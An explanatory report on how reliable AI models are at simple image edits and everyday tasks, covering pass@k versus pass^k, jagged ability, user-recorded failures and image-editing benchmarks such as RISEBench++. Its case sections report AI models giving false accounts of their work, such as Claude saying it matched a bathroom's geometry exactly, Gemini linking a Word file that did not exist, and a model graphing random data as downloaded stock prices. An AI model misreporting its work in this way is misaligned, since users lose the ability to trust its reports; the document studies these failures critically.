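# How reliable language models are on simple image edits and everyday tasks, and what that implies for high-stakes use

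## What reliability means and how it differs from capability

Reliability means how consistently, robustly and predictably an artificial intelligence (AI) model does a task, and how limited the harm is when it fails. Capability means what the model can do at least some of the time. Published test scores mostly measure capability, but anyone who uses a model for real work also depends on its reliability, which can be much lower than its capability.

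In September 2026, OpenAI's announcement *GPT-6 Astra* reported that the new model scored 97.6% on FrontierMath Tier 4. FrontierMath is a collection of research-level mathematics problems, and Tier 4 contains the 43 hardest. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, a typical problem in the collection takes a specialist several hours, and the hardest take several days. The model must submit a short program that returns the answer, and it gets no partial credit. Epoch AI, the research institute behind the test, keeps 41 of the 43 problems private, and 97.6% corresponds to 40 correct answers out of 41. On 12 September the Chinese outlet QbitAI (2026), in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!*, reported that Astra had solved the one problem that no earlier model had solved. Epoch then recorded 100% for a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, in a run that began on 29 September, according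 to LLM Reference's *FrontierMath Tier 4*, a page that republishes Epoch's data. OpenAI funded the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, and the company's table reports the best score at any effort setting. These are reasons for some caution about the exact figure, but less about the claim that these models can do mathematics of this kind.

By contrast, *Reasoning-Informed Visual Editing* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, October 2026) tested 58 image-editing methods, and the best, GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst, scored 56.6% on edits that require some reasoning. The two percentages come from different systems doing different tasks, so the gap between them isn't meaningful by itself. But it does raise the question of how much a user can infer from a model's best performances about its next attempt at an ordinary task.

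### Text models, image editors and agents

A language model, or text model, takes in text and produces text one token at a time. A token is a word or part of a word. The network computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. A multimodal model takes in or produces images as well as text. An image editor takes an image and a written instruction, such as "make the sofa green", and returns a changed image. An agent is a model that uses tools over several steps. For example, it might look up a booking in an airline's database, ask the customer a question, and then change the flight.

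The random draw is the main reason the same request can give different outputs. Once two runs differ by a single token, they continue from different texts, and an agent that takes a different first step gets different information for its second. *τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024), a test of customer-service agents, kept the customer's instructions and the database identical across runs so that the draw was the only source of variation, and the results still varied a lot. Always choosing the most likely token reduces this variation but does not eliminate it. Computers round their arithmetic, the rounding can depend on the order of operations, and a tiny difference can change which of two almost equally likely tokens is chosen.

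Image editors add a complication because most of them generate a whole new image instead of altering selected pixels. Many are diffusion models. A typical one compresses the source photograph into a grid of numbers, fills a second grid with random noise, and removes the noise in a series of steps, each guided by the instruction and the source. A decoder then turns the finished grid into pixels. Other editors are what Yang and colleagues call unified multimodal models, which handle both image understanding and generation in a single framework. These also usually produce a completely new image.

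In a conventional paint program, by contrast, the user selects the sofa and the program changes only the numbers that encode those pixels. A generative editor reproduces the wall behind the sofa only because it was trained to copy the source wherever the instruction asks for no change, and the wall may come out slightly altered. Preservation, which means leaving unchanged everything the instruction did not ask to change, is automatic in the paint program but a matter of degree in the generative editor. If the user feeds the result back in for another edit, small unrequested changes can accumulate, an effect known as drift.

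Software can work around the problem by pasting the original pixels back everywhere outside a chosen area. Agentic editors can also hand part of the job to ordinary image-processing code. Yang and colleagues built one with a planner that works out the desired result, an executor that combines a generative model with programmed editing tools, and a verifier that accepts the result or sends it back.

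### The parts of reliability

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) takes its account of reliability from aviation, nuclear power, car-making and process control, and develops twelve metrics from it. The paper divides reliability into four parts.

- Consistency is getting the same result when the same task runs again under the same conditions.
- Robustness is keeping performance when wording, format or tools change without changing the task. An agent that can handle "cancel my subscription" should also handle "end my plan".
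- Predictability concerns whether the model's stated confidence is any guide to its success. It has two aspects. Calibration is agreement between confidence and success rate, so that answers given with 80% confidence turn out right 80% of the time. Discrimination is how well the confidence separates successes from failures.
- Safety, in the narrow sense that Rabanser and colleagues give the word, is a limit on the damage that a failure does. A sorting error and a deleted database both count as one failed task in an average.

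A model can be perfectly calibrated but have no discrimination, meaning that its confidence does not help the user tell right answers from wrong ones. This happens when a model is right nine times in ten and reports 90% confidence for every answer.

Rabanser and colleagues treat all four parts of reliability as independent of capability, so a very capable system can be unreliable. A system with modest capabilities, such as a pocket calculator, can be highly reliable within its limits.

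### Counting successes: pass@k and pass^k

Two measures precisely distinguish capability from consistency. The first, pass@k ("pass at k"), is the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. It comes from tests of code generation, where a program can try out each attempt and discard the bad ones. The second, pass^k ("pass hat k"), is the chance that all k attempts succeed. Yao and colleagues proposed it for work such as customer service. The two measures are equal when there is only one attempt.

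To estimate them, a tester runs each task n times and counts the successes, c. The formulas, which Yao and colleagues average over all tasks, ask what would happen if one picked k of those n runs at random:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

Here C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. Suppose a model succeeds in six runs out of ten. There are 120 ways to choose three of those runs. Of these, 20 contain only successes, so pass^3 is 20/120, or 17%. Only 4 contain no successes, so pass@3 is 116/120, or 97%. Both figures come from the same ten runs, and a reader who sees only one of them will get a distorted picture of the model.

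The average success rate also doesn't show how failures are distributed across tasks. Two hypothetical models, Scatter and Gap, each average 90%. Scatter succeeds with probability 0.9 on each task, while Gap always solves nine tasks in ten and never solves the tenth.

| | Scatter | Gap |
|---|---|---|
| Average success, one attempt | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| pass@5 | 0.99999 | 0.90 |
| pass^5 | 0.59 | 0.90 |

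Scatter's pass^5 is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, and its pass@5 is one minus the chance of five failures in a row, which is 0.1 to the fifth power. Both of Gap's scores stay at 0.90 because repeating a task never changes its result. Any model that averages 90% has a pass^5 between Scatter's 0.59 and Gap's 0.90. *SEATauBench* (2026), which adapts this kind of agent test to Southeast Asian languages, divides pass^k by the single-attempt success rate to separate consistency from skill. With five attempts, that ratio is 1 for Gap and 0.66 for Scatter.

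Gap is usually the easier model to deploy safely. One round of testing reveals the task it cannot do, and the operator can send that task to a person. Given 1,000 requests spread evenly over the ten tasks, both models make about 100 errors. A reviewer can catch all of Gap's errors by reading only the 100 requests for the task it fails. Reading 100 of Scatter's answers at random catches about ten errors, and the reviewer has to read all 1,000 to catch the rest. Testing Scatter again does not help, because its failures turn up in new places.

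The advantage holds only if someone can recognise the type of request Gap fails on when it arrives, and if future requests resemble those in the test. If nobody thought to test that type, Gap will fail on it every time.

Scatter does better where answers are easy to check. With five attempts and a good checker, its success rate rises from 90% to 99.999%, whereas more attempts don't help Gap. In mathematics, for example, Radar Digital's *GPT-6.2 Astra solves 15 mathematical conjectures in 3 days* (2026) reports that the LuminaBench project claimed solutions to 15 open problems in November 2026, and that Lean 4, a program that checks formal proofs, verified them. If that is right, it hardly matters how many failed proofs the model produced first. Edited photographs have no such checker, so Yang and colleagues had to use human judges and a judge model, a model that grades another model's output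 and can itself be wrong. In a high-stakes role, where a single failure can kill, injure or cause large irreversible loss, the first attempt may also be the only one, so a high pass@k helps little unless something catches the bad attempts before they take effect.

Real models fall between Scatter and Gap. In 2024 Yao and colleagues found that GPT-4o, then a leading model, completed about 61% of their retail tasks in one attempt and about 25% in all eight attempts. If the model had had the same 61% chance of completing every task, it would have completed only 2% of them in all eight attempts, so it must have been dependable on some tasks and weak on others.

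OpenAI's figures for SRE-Bench, which tests whether a model can work out what software does without its source code, allow a similar calculation for more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol solved 55.9% of the tasks in one attempt and 68.7% within four. If it had been equally likely to solve every task, it would have solved 96% within four, so most of its failures were on tasks it never solved. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% in one attempt and 99.2% within four, so nearly all its failures were on tasks it could solve in another attempt. The stronger model therefore resembles Scatter, and the weaker one resembles Gap. One benchmark cannot establish a trend, but these results suggest that a model can become much more capable while its remaining errors become harder to predict. The figures also don't show how consistently Astra solves the same task, because a single-attempt rate of 88.0% is compatible with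 a pass^4 anywhere from 60% to 88%.

When GPT-5 Pro was new, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4: Battle Royale* reported two runs of the model on the 48 problems then in the tier. Each run solved six problems (13%), but not the same six. Together they solved eight, for a pass@2 of 17%, and only four (8%) were solved in both runs. The runs used different software around the model, so some of the difference may not be due to chance. Epoch has also pooled runs to estimate how many problems are within reach of current models. In *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models*, 32 runs of GPT-5 together solved 46% of the problems studied. Pooling runs is a sensible way to look for the limits of capability, but a user can't tell from the pooled score what to expect from the next run.

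### Jagged ability and simple tasks

Researchers call AI ability "jagged" when it is high on one task and low on another that seems equally hard to a person. In her talk *Taking Jaggedness Seriously*, Helen Toner traces the term to a study by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues. In a diagram she adapts from Mollick, a smooth line joins tasks of similar difficulty for people, and the frontier of what AI can do zigzags across it. In her first example, models from 2024, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, answered around half the questions on a test of doctoral-level science but struggled to say whether two lines in a picture crossed once or twice. In *Jagged Intelligence*, dsebastien attributes another example to the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, in which a model can reorganise a 100,000-line program but advises a user who wants their car washed to walk to the car wash.

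Jaggedness is uneven performance across different tasks, while inconsistency is uneven performance across repeated runs of the same task. Gap is extremely jagged but perfectly consistent, and Scatter is the reverse. Jaggedness does, however, undermine the first condition for Gap's advantage. An operator can guess a human colleague's weak spots from their strong ones, because someone who can do the hard part of a job can generally do the easy part. A jagged model may fail at tasks closely related to ones it does well, so the operator can find its weak spots only by testing it on the actual task.

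Toner gives several reasons to expect this unevenness to last. Reinforcement learning works best where a program can score the result, as in mathematics and code, and much useful work can't be scored that way. Some jobs depend on knowledge that nobody can paste into a prompt, some involve opponents who want the system to fail, and some require physical work. She allows that AI may still surpass people at most or all things in the long run, and that those who expect the weak spots to disappear, for example once AI automates its own research, may be right. Coey (2026), in *On Jaggedness*, observes that some people judge AI by its best performances and others by its worst, and that the choice tends to go with their overall view of what AI can do. The choice ought to depend on the use, because a hospital can't discard failures the way someone looking for a new proof can.

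"Simple" means easy for most people without special training, such as recolouring one object in a photograph, copying a document without changing it, or counting the crossings of two lines. The word describes human effort, not the computation involved. Multiplying two twenty-digit numbers is tedious for a person but trivial for a machine. Changing a door while reproducing the brick wall around it exactly may be easy for a person but hard for a system that has to generate every brick again. Not every image edit is simple in this sense. The edits that Yang and colleagues set require knowledge ranging from everyday common sense to academic subjects, so their 56.6% is not a score on simple edits alone.

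## Failures that users have recorded

Much of what people know about AI models getting easy requests wrong comes from users' own accounts. One of the fullest is *The Future of Everything is Lies, I Guess* (Kingsbury, 2026), an essay by the programmer Kyle Kingsbury dated 6 April 2026. Kingsbury occasionally gives a leading chatbot a task he thinks it might do well. He reports that he has never had what he would call a success, and that every task turned into a long argument. He tried ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude but does not say which versions. He calls the essay neither balanced nor complete and admits to simplifying complex stories for the sake of polemic, but he describes several requests in enough detail to show what went wrong.

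### A bathroom, a T-shirt and a stock chart

In January 2026 Kingsbury gave Gemini, Google's model, a grey rendering of a 3D model of a bathroom and asked it to apply some materials. Gemini returned an entirely different bathroom. He then got it to produce an image with the right geometry but no materials. After hours of further requests, about three-quarters of the materials were right, but the toilet was missing, a wall had been added and the room had changed shape. Kingsbury says Gemini "lied" to him throughout, a word he uses for any misleading output, though he says that a language model has no intentions.

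Kingsbury gave the same job to Claude, Anthropic's model. He notes that Claude can take in a picture but cannot return an edited one, and he thinks it should probably have refused. Instead it wrote thousands of lines of JavaScript that drew an animated 3D scene, and it replied that it had double-checked the work and matched the geometry of the source exactly. The scene was a jumble of polygons that looked nothing like a bathroom.

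Kingsbury spent 45 minutes on a simpler request, trying to get ChatGPT to put white patches on the shoulders of a blue T-shirt. ChatGPT turned the shirt grey, put the patches on the front, or removed them.

Some of Kingsbury's other examples come from friends and colleagues. One colleague asked a language model to analyse stock data. The model listed specific stocks, reported that it was downloading their prices and produced a graph. The data in the graph were random, but nobody realised this until they looked more closely. Another colleague showed Claude a photograph of snow on a barn roof and asked for an explanation. Claude gave the differential equations for a sagging beam fixed at one end, although the roof was holding up all of the snow and none of it hung over the edge. A friend argued with his Gemini-powered smart-home device about whether it could turn off the lights. Kingsbury does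 not say which of them was right, so that story shows little beyond a frustrating conversation.

### A logo, a document and a brighter photograph

Surge AI, a company that supplies data for training and testing models, asked 1,000 people for real conversations in which ChatGPT had let them down. It published some of them in a series called *Unsexy AI Failures*, with a round-by-round record of each.

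In one of these cases, an accountant named Kimberly had a nearly finished logo containing the word "STABILITY" and wanted to emphasise the letters "ABILITY". ChatGPT emphasised "TA". On the next attempt it picked the right letters but deleted the others, then it went back to "TA". According to Surge AI, when Kimberly asked whether it could do the job, ChatGPT replied that it could and described exactly what she wanted. It then returned the worst version so far, which kept almost nothing except the word itself. She gave up after five attempts and tried Gemini, which had just received a new image editor. Gemini first returned the original logo unchanged. It could describe the logo in precise detail when asked, but its edits did not match its descriptions, and even the closest was wrong.

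The journalist Barry Collins tried an updated ChatGPT image tool for business use. In *New ChatGPT Images*, he reports that its enhancements to pictures were hard to fault, but that it still altered a company logo.

In the other Surge case, which Surge AI dates to September 2025, a teacher named Josephina wanted the text of section 4 of a PDF without its footnotes or image captions. The PDF had a short summary of section 4 near the front and the full section later, and ChatGPT gave her the summary without asking which she meant. When she corrected it, ChatGPT wrote code to extract the text. The result began mid-sentence with a stray "47" and had spaces in the middle of words, which she noticed only when she opened the Word file. She spent seven more turns on corrections. Fixing the spacing left the line breaks wrong, fixing the line breaks left the footnotes in, and removing the footnotes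 broke the spacing again. After 25 minutes, she did the job by hand.

When she tried Gemini, she forgot to attach the file. Gemini analysed an unrelated academic paper it had found online, without pointing out that the file was missing. When she forgot again, it took a document from her Google Drive. Once it had the right file, it too returned the summary first. It later extracted the full section, with faulty paragraph breaks, and gave her a link to a Word version that did not exist. When she asked it directly to create a Word document, it replied that it could not.

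The photography writer Tom May asked ChatGPT to brighten a dull picture and make its colours punchier. The picture showed a hand holding a tablet with a website on the screen. In Digital Camera World's *ChatGPT is truly terrible at photo editing*, May reports that the edited version had a new hand, a tablet at a different angle, a different photograph of the singer Ed Sheeran on the screen, and partly unreadable website text. A similar request for a selfie produced a vividly bright picture of someone who resembled him but had the wrong mouth. May openly welcomes the failure as good news for professional photographers, but readers can check the changes in his before-and-after pictures.

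### Five kinds of failure

These cases contain five kinds of failure, often mixed together in one conversation.

| Kind of failure | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong change | The model attempts the requested change but gets it wrong | ChatGPT emphasises "TA" instead of "ABILITY" |
| Unrequested change | The model alters something the user wanted to keep | A request for more brightness produces a new hand |
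| Lost instruction | A correction or a later turn undoes something the user had already asked for | Footnotes stay in the text after Josephina asks for their removal |
| False report of success | The reply describes work that the output does not contain | Gemini links to a Word file that does not exist |
| Failure to refuse | The model attempts a task it cannot do | Claude writes code in answer to an image-editing request |

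A model can make the requested change and still fail to preserve the rest of the picture, as happened when it brightened May's photograph. Models lose earlier instructions only over several turns, so a test that allows one request per picture will miss this failure. The two failures can combine, as they did in the bathroom example, where each time Kingsbury got the model to meet one requirement, it stopped meeting another.

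A failure to refuse is harder to identify, because a few bad attempts don't prove that a model can't do a task. Claude's case is clear because it couldn't return an edited image. With the logo, another attempt in a new conversation might have worked.

False reports matter most to the person relying on the model because they hide the other failures. Anyone can see that a blue shirt has turned grey, but the stock chart looked plausible, and a user who accepted it could have made decisions based on invented numbers. Spoiling the T-shirt wasted 45 minutes, but failures like the chart better show what could go wrong in serious work, where the user may have no quick way to check. Surge AI makes a similar point about the logo, asking what would happen if the error were subtler and the task were in law, medicine or finance.

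Asking the model about its own work is a poor safeguard. Kingsbury argues that a language model answers questions about its behaviour as it answers any other question, by producing a likely continuation of the conversation. "Yes, I can do that" is a likely reply whether or not the edit will succeed. A commenter on the Language Log post *Another elephant in the room* (2025) reported asking Microsoft's Copilot for a room with no elephant and receiving a room with a tiny one. Copilot apologised, promised a truly empty room, and drew a bigger elephant. If a model sounds equally sure before good and bad results, its confidence doesn't help users tell which to expect. A handful of conversations can't show that this is always so, but they show that a confident reply can accompany a complete failure.

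### What a case report can establish

A well-documented case proves that a failure is possible. A single edited picture with the toilet missing refutes the claim that an image editor always keeps the contents of a room. Cases also help testers decide what to look for. Someone who had never seen the chart might test whether a model draws graphs neatly but never check where the numbers came from.

Collected cases cannot show how often a failure happens. Surge asked people specifically for conversations that had gone badly, then confirmed that other leading models struggled with the same tasks, so its collection would contain only failures however rare they were. OpenAI reports in *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026) that people create more than 3 billion images a week with its tools. Even if only one in a thousand went wrong, that would be more than 3 million bad images a week. Estimating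 a rate requires a sample of requests chosen without regard to the outcome. Taesiri, Bolton and colleagues (2025) use this kind of material in *Understanding Generative AI Capabilities in Everyday Image Editing Tasks*, drawing on real editing requests and the versions that freelance photo editors made in response.

Repeated failures within one conversation are somewhat more informative. If ChatGPT had a 90% chance of getting Kimberly's logo right on each independent attempt, five failures in a row would happen once in 100,000 conversations. This suggests that the failures weren't bad luck and that the model could rarely do the task, like the one task that the hypothetical model Gap always fails. But the attempts were not independent, because each new request joined a conversation that already contained the failed logos, which may have made the same mistake more likely. Making each of the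 five requests in a new conversation would have been a better test.

Small samples can also make models look more reliable than they are. Triple Whale's *Sixty Ads, Five Models* withdraws an earlier claim that garbled text in AI-generated images was a solved problem. That claim was based on a test of ten advertisements, none of which had garbled text. In a later round of sixty images, eight did. If every image had an 8 in 60 chance of garbled text, a set of ten would have none about one time in four.

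It is also hard to work out the cause of a failure from the edited image. May had heard from unofficial sources that ChatGPT redraws a photograph from a written description, without using the photograph itself. His pictures are consistent with that account, but equally consistent with an editor that receives the photograph and regenerates all of it imperfectly. The fault may also lie outside the model. In *How to preserve images during edits?*, a discussion on OpenAI's forum, one user advises against starting an edit from ChatGPT's image library, because the new chat has an "empty reference" to the picture. If that is right, the model may be redrawing an image it never received. One product can also use several editing methods. Grigonis, in *ChatGPT Photoshopped this photo for me*, describes an integration that lets ChatGPT make edits in Photoshop, which she stresses is not generative AI.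 A report that names only ChatGPT may therefore omit the fact that best explains the failure.

Finally, a recorded failure doesn't show how later models will perform. In *Rerunning experiments on text to image generation with unusual object/body part specifications*, the computer scientist Ernest Davis (2025) repeated 17 requests that he had tried in November 2024, all for generating pictures from text rather than editing them. He allowed three attempts at each and explained the mistake after a bad one. ChatGPT had failed 11 of the requests in November, but by July 2025 it failed only four of those 11. It could now draw a rabbit with four ears at the first attempt, but it still could not draw a bicycle without wheels and with its chain intact. Both rounds used a product called ChatGPT-4o, so two people who correctly report the same product name may not have tested the same system.

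### Trials of newer image models

ChatGPT's image tool has changed at least twice since Kingsbury's essay. Axios' *Hands-on with ChatGPT's powerful new image engine* (2026) reported on 22 April that Images 2.0 was live, and OpenAI released Images 2.5 on 8 September. The company describes Images 2.5 as better at changing only what the user asks for and at keeping earlier edits stable over several turns, but it gives no figures for either. It had made a similar claim about the December 2025 version, which it said "makes precise edits while keeping details intact" (quoted in Willison, 2025, *The new ChatGPT Images is here*). Kingsbury called his trouble with the T-shirt recent in April, so it probably came after that release. In the forum post *Image generator completely rewriting the style lately*, a ChatGPT user similarly complains that the tool redraws the whole picture in a different style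 when asked for small changes.

Nobody appears to have published results from rerunning Kingsbury's requests on image models from September 2026 or later, but two outlets tried Images 2.5 on comparable jobs. In Axios' *Hands on with ChatGPT's new image editor* (2026), a reporter uploaded a photograph of a friend's arm tattoo and described what the friend wanted added around it. The friend circled a part of the design she wanted changed, received revised designs, then asked for a compromise between them and got it. The reporter also found the new version much better at preserving the likeness of people and pets. The article describes a few tasks and gives no count of failures.

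*We Ran OpenAI’s New Image Model on Real Photos* (2026), from the photography site PhotoWorkout, came closer to testing preservation. The site's founder, Andreas De Rosi, gave four real photographs to GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst, the model that came first in Yang and colleagues' test. He asked for snow on a mountain landscape, studio lighting on a portrait, a midday street changed to a rainy night, and a black background behind some flowers. He used a single prompt for each edit and no manual cleanup. The mountain ridges, fence and cabins stayed in place, the portrait kept the man's face and earbud, and the street kept its buildings and trees. A model that can do this should have a better chance of keeping the toilet when it edits a photo of a bathroom.

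However, De Rosi judged the results by eye, and he warns that the model still regenerates the whole frame, so fine textures and small text will differ from the original. The rainy street also gained neon signs, and he doesn't quote the prompt, so it's unclear whether he asked for them. All four edits change the look of much of the picture, which makes small unrequested changes easy to overlook. They would be easier to notice in an edit such as a patch on a T-shirt, which should leave nearly everything else unchanged. Four successes are too few to show that failures have become rare, because a model that failed on half of such requests would still get four in a row right one time in sixteen.

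## Tests of single image edits

A benchmark improves on a trial like De Rosi's by fixing the list of requests in advance and scoring every editor's pictures by the same rules. Those rules greatly affect the result, since the same pictures can earn an editor an average score above 90 out of 100 and a pass rate of zero.

### How testers mark an edit

Recent benchmarks usually rate an edited picture separately on how well it follows the instruction, how well it preserves what should stay the same, and its visual quality, meaning the new parts look natural and have no blur or distortion. RISEBench++, on which GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst scored 56.6%, rates each from 1 to 5.

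One example in its marking guidelines starts from a picture of a white-faced clock with a silver frame, whose three hands lie beside it. The instruction is to assemble the clock so that it shows 9:45. The editor has to point the minute hand at the 9 and put the hour hand three-quarters of the way from 9 to 10. To earn 5 for preservation, it also has to keep the frame, the face and the shapes of the hands unchanged. The mark drops to 4 if one hand has a slightly different shape, and to 2 if the frame changes colour and the hands are the wrong shape. The preservation mark does not depend on whether the clock shows the right time.

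A judge model scores how well each edit follows the instruction by comparing the edited picture with a written description of the correct result, or with a reference picture where words would not be precise enough. It scores preservation by comparing the edited picture with the original. It is instructed to ignore anything a person would not readily notice, such as a slight shift in lighting or fine texture. An edit can therefore get full marks for preservation without copying the rest of the picture exactly, as a paint program would. Such small changes hardly matter in a holiday photograph, but they could matter a great deal in the small print of a scanned contract.

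Yang and colleagues count an edit as a success only if it gets full marks on every scale that applies, which is stricter than averaging the marks. Suppose an editor does everything right except that it always loses one small detail, such as a tattoo on someone's shoulder. It would get 5 for the instruction, 4 for preservation and 5 for quality every time. If a mark of 1 counts as 0 and a mark of 5 as 100, it would average 92 but never pass. A second editor that gets full marks on 60 pictures out of 100 and the lowest marks on the rest would average 60 and pass 60% of the time. Someone who needs finished pictures would prefer the second editor, though the first would be better for someone who can paint a tattoo back in.

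Sunburst's averages on RISEBench++ are 68.1 for the instruction, 96.3 for preservation and 98.0 for quality. KRIS-Bench, which also tests edits that require knowledge, reports only averages, and the two GPT-Image-2.5 models score 92.9 and 91.9 on it. The two benchmarks use different cases, so these figures don't isolate the effect of the marking rule, but they show that a score means little to a reader who doesn't know the rule.

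### Results on RISEBench++

RISEBench++ contains 1,000 cases in six categories, each with instructions in English and Chinese. Yang and colleagues used it to test 34 open-source models, 19 closed ones and 5 agentic systems. The table gives the percentage of cases passed with English instructions. HunyuanImage-3.0-Instruct is the best open-source model tested, and RISE-Agent is the researchers' own agentic editor, described earlier.

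| Category (number of cases) | What the editor has to do | Sunburst | Nano Banana Pro | RISE-Agent | HunyuanImage-3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporal (200) | Show something earlier or later in time | 67.5 | 63.0 | 58.5 | 30.5 |
| Causal (200) | Show the effect of an action or event | 69.0 | 71.0 | 58.0 | 37.5 |
| Spatial (200) | Rearrange objects or change the viewpoint | 64.0 | 51.5 | 37.5 | 29.5 |
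| Logical (200) | Solve a puzzle or continue a pattern | 27.0 | 36.0 | 39.0 | 7.0 |
| Counterfactual (100) | Fix an anomaly or draw something impossible | 72.0 | 65.0 | 66.0 | 21.0 |
| Hybrid (100) | Carry out three to five edits in a row | 39.0 | 38.0 | 28.0 | 0.0 |
| All (1,000) | | 56.6 | 54.6 | 48.0 | 23.0 |

Sunburst leads Google's Nano Banana Pro by 20 cases in 1,000, which could easily be chance. The differences between categories are much larger. Both models pass about two-thirds of the temporal and causal cases but roughly a third of the logical ones.

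In one of the logical cases, the picture shows a grid of lights, and the editor has to work out which cells a switching operation changes and redraw only those. Logical cases have no mark for visual quality, and the marks for instruction and preservation are all or nothing. The instruction mark is zero if any cell is in the wrong state, and the preservation mark is zero if the editor changes the grid's style or layout. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, an open-source model, altered nearly the whole grid, and several other models got some of the cells wrong. RISE-Agent changed exactly the right cells.

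Sunburst failed so many of these cases because it didn't find the right answer. Marks are all-or-nothing, and its instruction score on logical edits is 27.0, the same as its pass rate, so every time it found the right answer it also preserved the picture well enough to pass. Nano Banana Pro found the right answer in 38% of cases and passed 36%, so it failed to preserve the picture in only four of the cases it solved.

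Sunburst failed 28 of the 100 counterfactual cases. It averaged 99.5 for preservation, so it lost only two marks across all 100 pictures, and the same is true of visual quality. At least 24 of the 28 failures must therefore involve the instruction. Sunburst lost about 87 marks for the instruction in total, or on average at least three of the four available per failed case. Most of these pictures were clearly wrong, so a slightly more lenient pass rule would not have passed many of them.

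Translating an instruction doesn't change the task, so the Chinese version also gives a rough check on robustness. Sunburst's overall score barely changed, from 56.6% to 55.5%, while Nano Banana Pro's fell from 54.6% to 51.4% and RISE-Agent's from 48.0% to 40.3%. On counterfactual edits, Nano Banana Pro fell from 65% to 50%. Some of these differences are probably ordinary variation between runs, which a single comparison can't separate from the effect of language.

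### Working out the result and drawing it

Yang and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle for leading editors is now working out what the edited picture should show. These editors usually draw convincing pictures and preserve what they should. The averages for Sunburst fit this conclusion, as do human ratings. Four annotators marked 200 edits, half by Nano Banana Pro and half by the much weaker Qwen-Image-Edit-2511. Only 79 edits received full marks for following the instruction, compared with 125 for preservation and 183 for visual quality. This supports the view that following the instruction is the hardest part, but 75 edits fell short of full marks for preservation, so that problem can't be called solved for editors in general.

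The best evidence for the claim comes from an experiment with RISE-Agent, which draws with FLUX.2 Klein 9B, a fairly small open-source image model. That model passes 12.9% of the benchmark by itself. When the researchers added the language model GPT-5.1 as a planner to work out the intended result and describe it explicitly, the pass rate rose to 40.5%. The image model had not changed, so it could already draw many of the right pictures but needed to be told what to draw.

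The planner brought a smaller gain on the logical cases, where the pass rate went from 0.5% to 14.0%. Even with the solution to a Sudoku, a model fails if it can't write the right digit in the right square. The researchers therefore gave the system two sets of ordinary programs. Seven are solvers for tasks such as arithmetic, dates, shortest paths and Sudoku. The other twelve draw lines, edit text, recolour regions or move parts of the picture, and they change only the pixels that the plan specifies.

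With exact drawing tools, the pass rate rose from 14.0% to 32.0% on logical cases, but fell from 48.0% to 37.5% on spatial cases and from 58.0% to 50.5% on temporal cases. The researchers suggest that these tools suit diagrams and grids but produce unnatural results in photographs. This limits the approach, because many of the edits people ask for are to photographs.

The last component is the verifier, which can trigger at most two repairs and one new plan. Adding it raised the overall pass rate from 42.6% to 48.0%. Part of this gain may not be real, because the verifier is Gemini-3-Flash, the same model that scores instruction following and preservation in the benchmark. The system could be correcting its edits to match that model's judgments, including any mistakes it tends to make. The planner's much larger gain came before the verifier was added, so this concern doesn't apply to it.

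### Ordinary edits

RISEBench++ has few requests like "put white patches on the shoulders of this shirt", where the instruction already states the result. *Edit-Compass & EditReward-Compass* (2026) has more. The first of its two tests, Edit-Compass, has 2,388 cases, and its "general" category includes adding, removing, replacing, copying and resizing objects, and changing the style or background. The researchers tested 29 editors, none from OpenAI, and reported average scores out of 5.

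On general edits, Nano Banana Pro averaged 4.76 for following the instruction, 4.70 for preservation and 4.11 for visual quality. Qwen-Image-Edit-2511, the best open-source model overall, was close behind with 4.61, 4.39 and 3.75. The gap was wider on edits that required knowledge of the world, where Nano Banana Pro scored 4.33 for following the instruction and Qwen scored 2.33. On visual puzzles, the two models scored 3.61 and 1.26.

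The leading editors do well on ordinary requests, but an average of 4.76 out of 5 does not mean that they almost never fail, and it can't be compared directly with 56.6%. Nano Banana Pro averaged 4.70 for preservation. Since the lowest mark is 1, an edit can lose at most four marks on each scale, so at least 7.5% of its edits lost marks for preservation. The true share is probably higher, because few edits will have dropped from 5 to 1. By the same reasoning, at least 22% fell short of full marks for visual quality, so under the strict rule Nano Banana Pro could have passed at most about 78% of these ordinary edits.

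The category also leaves out some requests that a person would find easy, such as many of those in Edit-Compass's Complex Paint task, where the user draws arrows, circles or crosses on the picture to show what should change. Nano Banana Pro scored 3.65 on this task, and Qwen-Image-Edit scored 1.23, barely above the minimum. Both models scored higher on moving an object within a scene, at 4.03 and 3.59 respectively.

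*MIEScore* (Xu, Duan and colleagues, 2026) tested edits that combine two or more source pictures, such as putting a person from one photograph into the background of another. People rated 36,000 pictures from 12 editors, with 15 people rating each picture. GPT-Image-2 had the highest overall score, 58.7, followed by Nano Banana Pro with 56.2. The researchers rescaled each person's ratings so that 50 is about the average for all the pictures in the test. GPT-Image-2's score of 59.9 for following the instruction puts its pictures about 0.6 standard deviations above that average. The scores rank the editors but don't measure how many of their pictures people would accept, so Nano Banana Pro's 56.2 is not comparable to Sunburst's 56.6% pass rate on RISEBench++.

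Xu and colleagues did find that editors struggled to fit a subject into a new background and to replace text while keeping its original lettering. Replacing text is one of the simplest requests in the study, and users had similar trouble with logos.

*GRADE*, by Liu, Fan and colleagues (March 2026), tests models on image edits that require knowledge of academic subjects. Nano Banana Pro passed 46.2% of them. Several of the researchers also worked on RISEBench++, so the two sets of results are not fully independent.

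The next table sorts the main tasks by whether most people could easily say what the finished picture should look like, even if making it by hand might take some skill with editing software. Percentages are pass rates for GPT-Image-2.5 Sunburst on RISEBench++, and scores out of 5 are averages for Nano Banana Pro on Edit-Compass. The two can't be compared.

| Task | Easy for most people? | Result |
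|---|---|---|
| Add, remove, replace, copy or resize an object, or change the style | Yes | 4.76 for the instruction, 4.70 for preservation |
| Follow arrows, circles and crosses drawn on the picture | Yes | 3.65 |
| Show an everyday effect, such as an egg after it breaks | Yes | 79% |
| Correct or create an anomaly, such as an error in a body | Yes | 73% |
| Rearrange objects or show a scene from another viewpoint | Usually | 64% |
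| Apply stated rules in a puzzle, game or calculation | Sometimes | 33% |
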